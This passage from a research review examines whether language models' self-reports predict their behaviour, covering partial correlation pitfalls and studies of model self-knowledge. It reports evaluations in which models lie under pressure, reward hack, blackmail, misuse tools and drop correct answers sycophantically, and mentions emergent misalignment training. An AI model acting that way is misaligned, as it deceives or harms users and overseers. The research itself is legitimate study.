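Most of this increase comes from the denominator of the partial correlation formula. Exclamation marks account for 17% of the variation in self-reports and almost none in the judges' ratings, so removing that 17% makes the self-reports match the ratings better. Reply length may explain much of the remaining rise from 0.60 to 0.67. Models that describe themselves as responsive tend to write shorter replies (−0.26), while the judges rated longer individual replies slightly higher (0.13).

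The partial correlation of 0.67 suggests that these three features don't explain why self-reports agree with the judges. The rise from 0.53 to 0.67 doesn't make the questionnaire a better predictor, since its ordinary scores still correlate at 0.53. The rise also may not be real, because with 25 models and three controls, the 95% confidence interval for 0.67 runs from about 0.35 to 0.85, which includes 0.53. The partial correlation with the human ratings, 0.30, is not significant, and its interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.64.

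Length matters far more for another factor, verbosity. The judges' verbosity ratings correlate 0.87 with word count, and the human ratings correlate 0.44 with it. The two sets of ratings correlate 0.53 with each other, and controlling for word count would lower that to about 0.33. The lost agreement wouldn't be spurious, though, because length is a large part of what people mean by verbosity.

### Could one factor explain all three measures?

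Self-reports, judges and humans might all be measuring the same thing with different amounts of noise. Contreras tested this by assuming that a single factor, such as the model's true responsiveness, is all that connects them. Let a, b and c be the correlations of that factor with the self-reports (S), the judges' ratings (J) and the human ratings (H), none of them negative. Then

r(SJ) = ab, r(JH) = bc, r(SH) = ac.

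Multiplying the first two gives

r(SJ) × r(JH) = ab²c = b² × r(SH).

Since b is a correlation, b² can't exceed 1, and so

r(SH) ≥ r(SJ) × r(JH).

In other words, if self-reports agree with the judges and the judges agree with people, self-reports must agree with people at least this much. For responsiveness, the minimum correlation is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31 (0.32 from the unrounded figures), but the observed correlation is only 0.18. Solving for b² gives 0.31/0.18, or about 1.7, which is impossible because it would mean that the judges' ratings share 170% of their variation with the factor.

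The bound is related to partial correlation because r(SH) − r(SJ) r(JH) is the numerator of the partial correlation between self-reports and human ratings, controlling for the judges' ratings. A single-factor model requires this difference to be zero or positive. The published correlations give about −0.19, so among models that the judges rate equally, those that describe themselves as more responsive tend to get slightly lower ratings from people.

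However, 25 models are too few to reject a single factor. The observed correlation is 0.14 below the bound, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to +0.07. If the true partial correlation were −0.19, a study would need about 200 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. An earlier version of the analysis rejected a single factor, but it had averaged items that ran in opposite directions. The result became inconclusive once Contreras corrected the scoring.

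The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was just significant (p = 0.04), but it would not be significant after correcting for tests of all five factors. Noise in the human ratings is a poor explanation for the shortfall, because it would lower r(SH) and r(JH) in the same proportion, so the bound would fall along with the observed correlation.

Contreras suggests that self-reports and LLM judges' ratings may both reflect an idea, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The evidence for this explanation is thin, but the practical risk exists even if it is wrong. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges' ratings would find a correlation of 0.53 and might well conclude that the questionnaire works.

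### How rarely researchers use it

Few studies of language models' self-reports control for a third variable, and most of those that do control for one that is not in the table.

Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve model configurations to predict how often they would do something, such as drop a correct answer, under the conditions of nine evaluations. Some conditions produce the behaviour in most models, so a prediction can be accurate without reflecting anything specific to the model that makes it. They therefore controlled for the average behaviour of other models. After this adjustment, direct self-reports had an average partial correlation of 0.04 with measured behaviour (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.14). The ordinary correlation was also 0.04, so there was little correlation for the adjustment to remove.

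When the models could see the exact test questions, the ordinary correlation was 0.24 and the partial correlation 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Most of the remaining correlation came from the evaluations of sycophancy and demographic bias. These correlations are across conditions within a model, so they don't show whether self-reports can rank different models.

Plisiecki and colleagues separated inner-life content from social desirability by putting six properties of the questionnaire items into one regression. The standardised coefficients for inner-life content (0.23) and desirability (−0.41) were almost the same as their simple correlations with the common component (0.23 and −0.39). How positive an item sounds also correlated with the component (−0.32), but its coefficient in the regression was no longer clearly different from zero, probably because it overlaps with desirability.

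For state measures, the closest case is Martorell and Bianchi's work, which controlled for the turn of the conversation. Over ten turns, models' ratings of their own impulsivity rose by 0.30 points and the matching probe scores by 0.64 standard deviations. Two measures that both drift upwards will correlate even if they are unrelated at any given turn. Controlling for the turn removes this shared drift, and it left only a weak link between the ratings and the probe scores taken before the question (0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score). The ratings of the four different states still correlated with one another at 0.23 on average, while the probe scores before the question correlated at −0.10. A general tendency to give high or low ratings could produce that difference, and controlling for the turn doesn't remove such a tendency.

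Other researchers control for a second trait. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) relates pairs of Big Five scores to models' task performance, so each coefficient describes one trait while controlling for the other. The paper justifies this by treating the Big Five as independent of each other. If they were, controlling for one would barely change the other's coefficient. But in the study of 244 models, four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more. At 0.92, controlling for one trait leaves only 15% of the variation in the other, and in a real questionnaire much of that could be noise.

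No known study correlates a trait scale with a state scale in language models while controlling for a third variable, though one may exist. Plisiecki and colleagues may already have the data to do this. Their questionnaires include the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, but they appear to have scored its trait and state halves as one scale. "I feel pleasant" and "I feel secure" appear in both halves, and the researchers report merging two repeated items.

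Anyone who scored the trait and state halves separately would need to control for the common component, because it could easily create a correlation between them. The component's median correlation with the 45 questionnaire scores is 0.73. Two scales that each correlated with it at that level, in the same direction, would correlate with each other at 0.73², or about 0.53, even if they shared nothing else. Controlling for the component would reduce a trait–state correlation of 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.15. The component should be calculated from the other 44 questionnaires, because controlling for one that included the anxiety items would remove some of the anxiety scores along with the response tendency.

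## When partial correlation gives the wrong answer

A tester can compute a partial correlation with any third variable Z, including one that is measured badly, one that the trait influences, or one that means almost the same as the trait. As a result, a correlation can remain after controlling for Z even though Z explains all of it, or disappear even though the trait matters.

### Noise in the control

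Suppose social desirability is the only reason that agreeableness ratings go with warm replies. It correlates 0.60 with the ratings and 0.70 with warmth, so the ratings and warmth correlate at 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. Controlling for social desirability itself would bring that to zero. But a tester can only control for a measure of it, and if the measure's reliability is 0.60, noise multiplies both of its correlations by √0.60. They fall to 0.46 and 0.54, and the partial correlation is

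(0.42 − 0.46 × 0.54) / √[(1 − 0.46²)(1 − 0.54²)] ≈ 0.23.

The tester would conclude that agreeableness predicts warmth beyond social desirability, which is false in this example.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) describes a simulation of 120 summer days on which temperature affected both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. This false partial correlation was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

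Larger samples make the problem worse because any leftover correlation becomes easier to detect. The table gives approximate figures for the agreeableness example. With a perfect control, the false-positive rate would be 5% at any sample size.

| Reliability of the control | Partial correlation left | False positives with 25 models | False positives with 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
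| 0.8 | 0.13 | 9% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 18% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 30% | 99% |

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to the assumption that the predictor and the control are equally reliable. Under that assumption, a very noisy control comes with a very noisy predictor, which correlates with almost nothing and so produces few false positives. If only the control gets noisier, the false partial correlation always grows, so a very poor control is worse than a mediocre one.

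Some natural controls for language models are noisy. One way to measure social desirability is to subtract a model's score on single items from its score on the same items in a batch. Suppose the two scores each have a reliability of 0.80, have equal variances, and correlate at 0.60. The reliability of the difference is then (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.50, because the subtraction removes much of the systematic variation but keeps the noise from both scores.

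### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A control variable can be the wrong one to use even when it is measured perfectly. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) sorts controls by their place in the chain of causes. Three cases matter most here.

| Role of Z | What affects what | Example | Result of controlling for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Z affects both trait score and behaviour | Training to please users raises both agreeableness ratings and warmth | Removes a false link |
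| Mediator | The trait affects Z, and Z affects behaviour | A generally anxious model is more anxious in this conversation, and so apologises more | Removes a real effect |
| Collider | Trait and behaviour both affect Z | Friendliness and accuracy both make a company more likely to release a model | Creates a false link |

A state score is a mediator, because a trait can influence behaviour on a given occasion only through the respondent's condition on that occasion. In the earlier example, the trait contributed 0.30 of the variance in behaviour, the occasion 0.50 and error 0.20, so a perfect trait questionnaire correlated 0.55 with behaviour and a perfect state measure 0.89. The trait and the state correlate at √(0.30/0.80), or about 0.61. Since 0.61 × 0.89 is also 0.55, controlling for the state reduces the trait's correlation with behaviour to exactly zero. Zero is the right answer to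 whether the trait adds anything once the state is known, but the wrong answer to whether a more anxious model would behave differently.

Controlling for a state can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose trait anxiety correlates 0.50 with the state score but has no influence on how often a model apologises. Testers assign upsetting conversations at random, and having one correlates 0.60 with both the state score and apologies. The state score and apologies then correlate at 0.36, and the partial correlation between trait anxiety and apologies, controlling for the state score, is −0.22. Among models with the same state score, those with higher trait anxiety have on average had calmer conversations, so they apologise less.

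*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) explains colliders with two coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows that the other coin is a head. Selecting cases for a study can have the same effect as controlling for a collider. Suppose self-rated agreeableness and accuracy under pressure are unrelated among a company's candidate models, and the company adds the two scores, weighted equally, and releases the top half. If the scores are normally distributed, their correlation among the released models is about −0.47, or about −0.71 if the company releases only the top tenth. Outside testers would see that more agreeable models tend to be less accurate under pressure and might blame agreeableness, when the correlation arose because an inaccurate candidate had to be very agreeable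 to be released.

Companies probably don't choose models by questionnaire scores, but choosing them by users' ratings of friendliness could have a similar effect. The size of the bias depends on how strict the selection is. Munafò and colleagues simulated mild selection of about 500,000 people from nine million, and the false effect of a genetic score on an unrelated outcome averaged at most 0.008 standard deviations. A study of 25 models could not detect a bias that small.

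Testers can also introduce a collider. If friendliness and accuracy are unrelated but each correlates 0.60 with a model's score in a public ranking, controlling for the ranking produces a partial correlation of −0.56. Excluding models carries a similar risk. Coda-Forno and colleagues kept only models that answered consistently, which could distort a correlation if both the trait and the behaviour affect consistency.

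The correlations alone can't show which role Z has. Zoh and colleagues point out that reversing the arrow between Z and the predictor turns a confounder into a mediator without changing any of the correlations. In the agreeableness example, the correlations could still be 0.60, 0.70 and 0.42 if agreeableness made models give flattering answers and that habit made their replies warm. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* therefore asks researchers to propose and defend a causal structure before choosing controls, and notes that they rarely justify their choice in print.

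The same uncertainty applies to the controls that Contreras used for reply length, formatting and exclamation marks. If these features only sway the judges, controlling for them makes sense. But a model might adapt to its users partly by giving them longer and better organised replies. Length and formatting would then be mediators, and controlling for them would remove some of the behaviour that the questionnaire should predict.

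### When the control overlaps with the trait

Agreeableness and social desirability are hard to separate because being kind and forgiving is itself desirable. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) lists five possible reasons for a correlation between two ratings. The characteristics may share a cause, one may affect the other, or their descriptions may overlap in meaning. The rater may also like or dislike whoever is being rated, or have a habit such as agreeing with everything. Controlling for social desirability makes sense if its correlation with agreeableness comes from self-flattery, but if the correlation comes from overlapping meaning, the control removes part of agreeableness itself.

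The residual, the part of a score that Z doesn't predict, can rank models very differently from the original score. Suppose agreeableness and social desirability correlate at 0.80. Model A is two standard deviations above average on both, so its residual is 2 − 0.80 × 2 = 0.4. Model B is average on agreeableness and one standard deviation below average on social desirability, so its residual is 0 − 0.80 × (−1) = 0.8. Model B now ranks above model A, although its agreeableness score is two standard deviations lower. The residual measures how far a model's agreeableness score exceeds what its other flattering answers predict. A model can therefore get a high residual by describing itself as lazy and anxious, because those answers lower the prediction.

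The original score and the residual correlate at √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the trait and the control. For an r of 0.80, that is 0.60. The residual is also less reliable. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, give the formula

reliability of the residual = (reliability of the score − r²) / (1 − r²).

A scale with a reliability of 0.80 drops to 0.73 if it correlates 0.50 with the control, and to 0.54 if it correlates 0.75.

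In a study of men in prison, Lynam and colleagues showed how much controlling one scale for another can change what it measures. Their questionnaire measured two kinds of aggression: proactive (unprovoked, to get something) and reactive (in response to a threat). The two scales correlated at 0.80 and were related to other personality scores in almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.98 on an index where 1 means identical. After the researchers controlled each scale for the other, the similarity fell to 0.02. Before the control, proactive aggression was related to fearlessness, with a coefficient of 0.37, but only weakly to coldheartedness, at 0.10. Afterwards, the coefficient was about zero for fearlessness and 0.34 for coldheartedness. Someone who combined the two sets of results would conclude that proactively aggressive men are both fearless and coldhearted, although each version of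 the scale was clearly related to only one of those traits.

Specialists can't easily work out what a residual measures by thinking about it. *Perils of partialing* asked researchers in clinical, social and personality psychology to take pairs of overlapping measures, such as anxiety and depression, and predict how each would relate to personality traits after controlling for the other. Their predictions were generally poor. Lynam and colleagues advise reporting the ordinary correlations beside the partial ones and applying any conclusion from a partial correlation only to the residual. For language models, a partial correlation for agreeableness therefore can't show whether the agreeableness score on a standard questionnaire is useful.

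### Small samples and related models

Most comparisons between models also have too few cases for a precise partial correlation. The interval given earlier for Contreras's partial correlation of 0.30 between self-reported responsiveness and human ratings, with 25 models and three controls, comes from this calculation:

z = ½ ln(1.30/0.70) ≈ 0.31

standard error = 1/√(25 − 3 − 3) ≈ 0.23

0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.23, or −0.14 to 0.76.

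Converting the limits back to correlations gives −0.14 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative relation to a strong positive one. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study would need about 88 models for an 80% chance of a significant result.

This calculation treats the 25 models as independent, but models from the same company often share training data and methods, and one may start from another's weights. If a company's training makes its models both describe themselves as cautious and refuse many requests, testing five of them partly repeats the same test.

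A rough formula shows the cost. For n models in families of m, the equivalent number of independent models is

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC(X) × ICC(Y)],

where each ICC is the share of variation in a score that lies between families. If both shares are 0.5, 25 models in five families of five are worth about 12 independent models. Contreras's sample is better, because 13 of the 17 developers contributed only one model. Under the same assumption, it is worth about 20, and the interval for 0.30 widens to roughly −0.21 to 0.68. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, no correlation of 0.20 or more in size changed sign.

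How similar models from the same family are probably depends on the measure. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model. The rankings for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, correlated at 0.44, while rankings for models from different families were nearly unrelated. That is only one pair from the same family, however, and another OpenAI pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro, scored far apart on the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found.

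Developer names don't always show which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the weights of 21 public models with the same architecture and found that they belonged to six independent groups. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. A tester who grouped models by developer would have treated those two as unrelated.

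### Opposite correlations between and within models

In the invented figures for models A, B and C, the correlations between and within models had opposite signs. Pooling the runs combines the two correlations:

r(pooled) = √[ICC(X) × ICC(Y)] × r(between) + √[(1 − ICC(X)) × (1 − ICC(Y))] × r(within).

Here, each ICC is the share of variation that lies between models. Suppose it is 0.60 for agreeableness ratings and 0.50 for the rate at which models drop correct answers under pressure. Models that their developers trained harder to please rate themselves as more agreeable and drop more answers, so the correlation between models is 0.50. Within each model, a system prompt asking for care and consideration raises the ratings and also makes the model check its answers, so the correlation is −0.40. The pooled correlation is then

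0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × (−0.40) ≈ 0.10.

A tester who saw only the 0.10 would think that agreeableness hardly mattered, though it is related to the behaviour in both comparisons.

A control variable can only remove variation at the level where it varies. Parameter count is the same in every run of a model, so it can't explain why one run differs from another. Temperature can't explain differences between models if every model ran at the same temperatures equally often. Controlling for model identity, with one indicator variable per model, removes all differences between models and leaves a partial correlation of −0.40. That would mislead someone choosing between models, because the more agreeable models in this example give in more.

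The within-model correlation may also differ from one model to another. In the same-session experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, the overall average was 0.25, but the correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Alternatives to partial correlation

Three other approaches deal with different parts of these problems:

| Problem | Mixed model | Latent-variable model | Change of design |
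|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy control | No help | Corrects for noise if the reliability estimates are good | Can make the control unnecessary |
| Mediator or collider used as a control | No help | Helps only if the assumed causes are right | Random assignment shows what affects what |
| Related models | Allows for families | Needs an added level for families | Test more independent models |
| Opposite relations at two levels | Estimates each separately | Needs an added level for models | Vary the conditions within every model |

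A mixed model is a regression that allows for groups in the data, such as runs of the same model. For run j of model i, a simple version is

behaviour = a + w(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + b x̄ᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

The questionnaire score is x, and x̄ᵢ is model i's average score. The slope w describes differences between runs of one model, and b describes differences between models. The term uᵢ covers whatever else makes a model's behaviour generally high or low, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation in each run. A tester can add a similar term for each model family, or let w differ from model to model.

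Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) studied two grammatical features using a statistical model with separate parts for language families and individual languages. This model fitted the data far better than one that treated the languages as independent. The features correlated across families, but the results did not show whether they also correlated within families. Language model families would raise the same problem, since most contribute only a few models to a study.

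Whether a result is significant can depend on how the analysis handles groups. Contreras analysed the 906 human ratings directly, using several methods that account for repeated ratings. Self-reported verbosity significantly predicted the ratings with one method, but not with a mixed model that had terms for groups. No other factor was significant with any method. Han and colleagues fitted mixed models to all their language models together and to the Llama and Qwen families separately. In the Qwen family, every trait was related in the expected direction to how steady a model's confidence stayed, but this was not true of the Llama family or of all the models together. Combining the families would therefore hide a real difference or give too much weight to a chance one.

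Latent-variable models account for noise in the scores by treating several items as imperfect measures of one trait and estimating the relations between the traits themselves. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this with 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, such as yelling at a stranger. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' extraversion scales often seemed to predict the same behaviour independently of each other, even though they are supposed to measure the same trait. This almost never happened in the latent-variable models.

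Such models need more cases than most studies of language models have. With only one score for each variable, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of assumed reliabilities. If R is the reliability of the control, the partial correlation corrected for its noise is

[R × r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)] / √[(R − r(XZ)²)(R − r(YZ)²)].

In the previous section's example, the observed correlations were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and the partial correlation was 0.14. The corrected value is 0.06 if the social desirability measure has a reliability of 0.90, −0.05 if the reliability is 0.80, and −0.26 if it is 0.70. A tester who can't show that the reliability is above 0.84 therefore can't tell whether the remaining relation is positive or negative.

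Latent-variable models can also give wrong answers, because they treat anything that all the items share as part of the trait. If a scale has only forward-keyed items, that includes a tendency to agree. Balanced keying cancels most of this tendency even if it isn't measured. Measuring the behaviour in a separate session similarly stops the questionnaire from priming it.

Random assignment can remove the influence of a shared prompt. A tester could draw one persona at random for the questionnaire and another for the task, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues used the same persona for both. If the two measures still correlated across many models, the personas could not have caused the correlation. The tester could then compare it with the correlation under matching personas to see how much the shared prompt adds.

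Researchers could test whether a trait itself affects behaviour by training randomly chosen copies of one open model to be more agreeable. The copies would not differ systematically before the training, though the training might change more than agreeableness. Nobody outside the companies that develop them can do this with most commercial models, so comparisons between those models will still depend on statistical controls.

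## Whether a self-report is about the model or about AI assistants in general

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly using only what it has learned about AI assistants in general. Suppose AI assistants change their answers more often when a user doubts them on law questions than on arithmetic. A model that has learned this from text about AI assistants could report the same tendency in itself and be right. Its self-report would then correlate with its behaviour only because the model resembles the assistants it learned about.

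The characteristics that assistants share are therefore a third variable, which an ordinary correlation can't separate from self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to separate the two by testing whether a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour better than answers about something else.

### Predicting rates of behaviour

The study, published in September 2026, covers twelve model entries. Six are small to mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning off and with a little reasoning. Seven of the nine evaluations measure demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, accuracy on exam questions, sycophancy, picking a wrong answer because it earns more points (reward hacking), lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two use a simulated airline help desk and record how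 often the model breaks company policy and how often it passes the customer to a human.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each exam subject is a condition, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict these rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions. They then averaged the correlations over all models and evaluations, counting the correlation as zero when a model predicted the same rate for every condition.

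| Who answers, and about whom | Given a description | Given the model's record on other conditions | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | – | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.10 | – | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | – | 0.28 | – |

The models predicted their own behaviour better with more information, but asking specifically about the model itself didn't improve the predictions. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which required no questions and correlated 0.53 with the behaviour of the model under test.

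Shared knowledge could easily produce a correlation of 0.24. A model's predictions would only need to correlate 0.45 with the other models' average behaviour, since 0.45 × 0.53 is about 0.24.

The 0.04 correlation for direct self-report is weaker evidence against self-report than it seems, because these rates are hard to predict. Blandfort and Pawar also had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured what each model did in them. Behaviour in these scenarios correlated only 0.14 with behaviour in the evaluations, although the correlation was 0.56 for harmful acts such as blackmail.

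### How much is there to know?

A low correlation could also mean that the measured rates are mostly noise. Suppose a model's true rates of dropping answers average 30% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across subjects, and the tester asks 20 questions per subject. The true variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the noise adds about 0.30 × 0.70/20, or 0.0105. The reliability is 0.0225/0.033, or 0.68, so even a perfect prediction of the true rates would correlate only √0.68, or about 0.83, with the measured ones, a limit called the noise ceiling.

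Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each of the 108 pairs of model and evaluation and dropped 15 pairs. Six had a reliability below 0.5. In the other nine, eight of them from the three frontier models, the model didn't show the behaviour in any condition, so there was nothing to rank. For the remaining pairs, predictions made with the exact items typically reached about 27% of the ceiling.

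There must also be something specific to the model for it to know. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share of the reliable variation is

1 − (r/c)².

Dividing the correlation r by the ceiling c corrects it for noise, and squaring the result gives the share of variance that the other models' average explains. The rest is the model-specific share. For sycophancy, r averaged 0.67. With the ceiling of 0.83 from the example, the model-specific share would be 1 − (0.67/0.83)², or about 0.35.

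The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models do poorly on the same subjects. A model's failure to show self-knowledge on exams is therefore weak evidence that it lacks it. The share was 0.76 for demographic bias and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy, though the airline figure is rough because it comes from only seven test conditions. Direct self-reports did no better on these two evaluations, where there was more room to show self-knowledge. Their correlations were −0.11 for demographic bias and 0.01 for airline policy.

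The share is an upper limit on what a model could report, because a model may have stable peculiarities that it cannot describe. The share also depends on which other models the model is compared with.

### Taking the model out of the question

The strongest evidence that the answers are generic comes from asking about AI agents in general instead of the model itself. Predictions made with the exact items in view were slightly better when they were about AI agents in general, by 0.03 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.10).

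The 0.35 for other models' answers overstates how much better they are, because averaging about ten models' answers cancels much of the noise in each. If single answers from other models correlate 0.25 with the target's behaviour and 0.45 with each other, an average of ten will correlate

0.25 × √[10/(1 + 9 × 0.45)] ≈ 0.35.

In a fairer comparison, each model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of each other model. The answers therefore described other models almost as well as the model that gave them.

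A model's answer to a question about AI agents in general may still depend partly on the model itself. In a preliminary test on exam accuracy, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict the results of another, named model. The predictions correlated 0.21 with the named model's results and 0.28 with the predicting model's own results. A model probably works out its own answer when it reads an exam question, and that answer then affects its prediction, whichever model the prediction is about. The equal scores for "you" and "AI agents in general" therefore show that the word "you" adds nothing, but they don't prove that the predictions contain nothing specific to the model.

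Models also gained no more from reading their own records than from reading other models' records. When every small model read every small model's record, predictions averaged 0.24 from the model's own record and 0.25 from another model's.

Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On four evaluations that suited both groups, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones (interval −0.12 to 0.17). Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to give more accurate self-reports (r = 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

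### The self-flattering shift

The word "you" did change the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when models could see the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. This is the same bias towards making a good impression that affects trait scales.

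A self-report that understates all the risks could still rank situations correctly. Self-reports on tool misuse didn't, because every model predicted 0% in every condition. These predictions were on average 42 points too low.

A more flattering answer can be more accurate. On reward hacking, self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. On the other five harmful behaviours, answers to the general question were closer to the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating on new data.

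### How these controls compare with partial correlation

Partial correlation removes shared behaviour by arithmetic, whereas the other controls change the experiment.

| Control | Evidence for self-knowledge | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about AI agents in general | The model's answers about itself predict its behaviour better | It may draw on its own reaction to the items in both cases |
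| Ask other models about themselves | Its own answers predict its behaviour better | Averaging gives the other models an advantage |
| Score its answers against other models' behaviour | Its answers fit its own behaviour best | Similar models fit each other well too |
| Partial correlation, controlling for other models' behaviour | A correlation remains | A generic insight that the average misses also leaves a correlation |

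Asking about AI agents in general instead of about "you" doesn't require a linear relation or a well-measured third variable. But the two sets of answers can predict behaviour equally well for different reasons. With the exact items in view, they correlated only 0.43 across conditions, so either set could contain information that the other lacks.

Partial correlation can detect information specific to the model even when shared knowledge accounts for most of a prediction. As reported in the section on partial correlation, the value was 0.04 for direct self-reports, which is no clear evidence of such information, and 0.12 for predictions made with the exact items. The 0.12 is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the control, an average of about ten models, measures shared behaviour imperfectly and so leaves in some of the shared correlation.

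Blandfort and Pawar also combined the two approaches. They subtracted each model's general answer from its answer about itself, and the other models' average rate from its own measured rate. If asking a model about "you" drew on self-knowledge, the two differences should correlate. The correlations in four versions of the test ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was clearly different from zero.

### Models that predict themselves better than others can

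Other experiments have found knowledge that seems specific to the model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies. A typical question gives a prompt and asks what the second character of the model's reply would be, or whether the reply would favour the option that brings in more money. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

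The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. If training data were the only source of knowledge, the two models should have done about equally well in each comparison. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was under one percentage point.

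In a further test, training GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its behaviour. The training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. General knowledge about AI assistants is unlikely to explain predictions that follow a change in one particular model.

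Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself, internally working out its reply and then reporting the property it was asked about. Their models failed when the reply would be long, for example when asked to name the main character of a story they would write. The models also could not detect biases in their own answers.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects that a model always resembles itself more than any other model. Llama might therefore predict Llama better than GPT-4o does simply because the two work differently. The researchers tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. Among other questions, they asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences.

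Song, Mahowald and Hu found that the more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. After they controlled for this similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected. Their regression works like a partial correlation with similarity as the third variable.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict their own behavior, and before such training, Binder and colleagues' models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. If a model predicts its behavior by simulating itself, a near-identical copy should also predict it well, because the copy would run nearly the same simulation. A tester without such a copy can still learn something from the model that another model couldn't provide.

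Models may not always need special training to have an advantage in predicting themselves. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models such as GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their own reply and their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). But the comparison didn't control for similarity between models, so Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection fully applies.

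A model can also predict itself well without being aware of its internal processes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but doesn't count this as explicit awareness. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise argue that using internal information differs from representing it as one's own. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants to predict behaviour.

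### Models trained into new tendencies

Giving a model a tendency at random would rule out general knowledge more cleanly, since text about AI assistants could not reveal which tendency the model received. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) comes close to this design by training models to make choices using particular weights for different attributes and then asking them to report the weights. According to Singh and colleagues, the weights were randomly generated, and the models reported them accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate.

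Singh and colleagues add that the reports may come from stored knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. Stored knowledge would be enough to answer a trait questionnaire, because its questions are about what the respondent is generally like.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested self-ratings after a more worrying change in behavior. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

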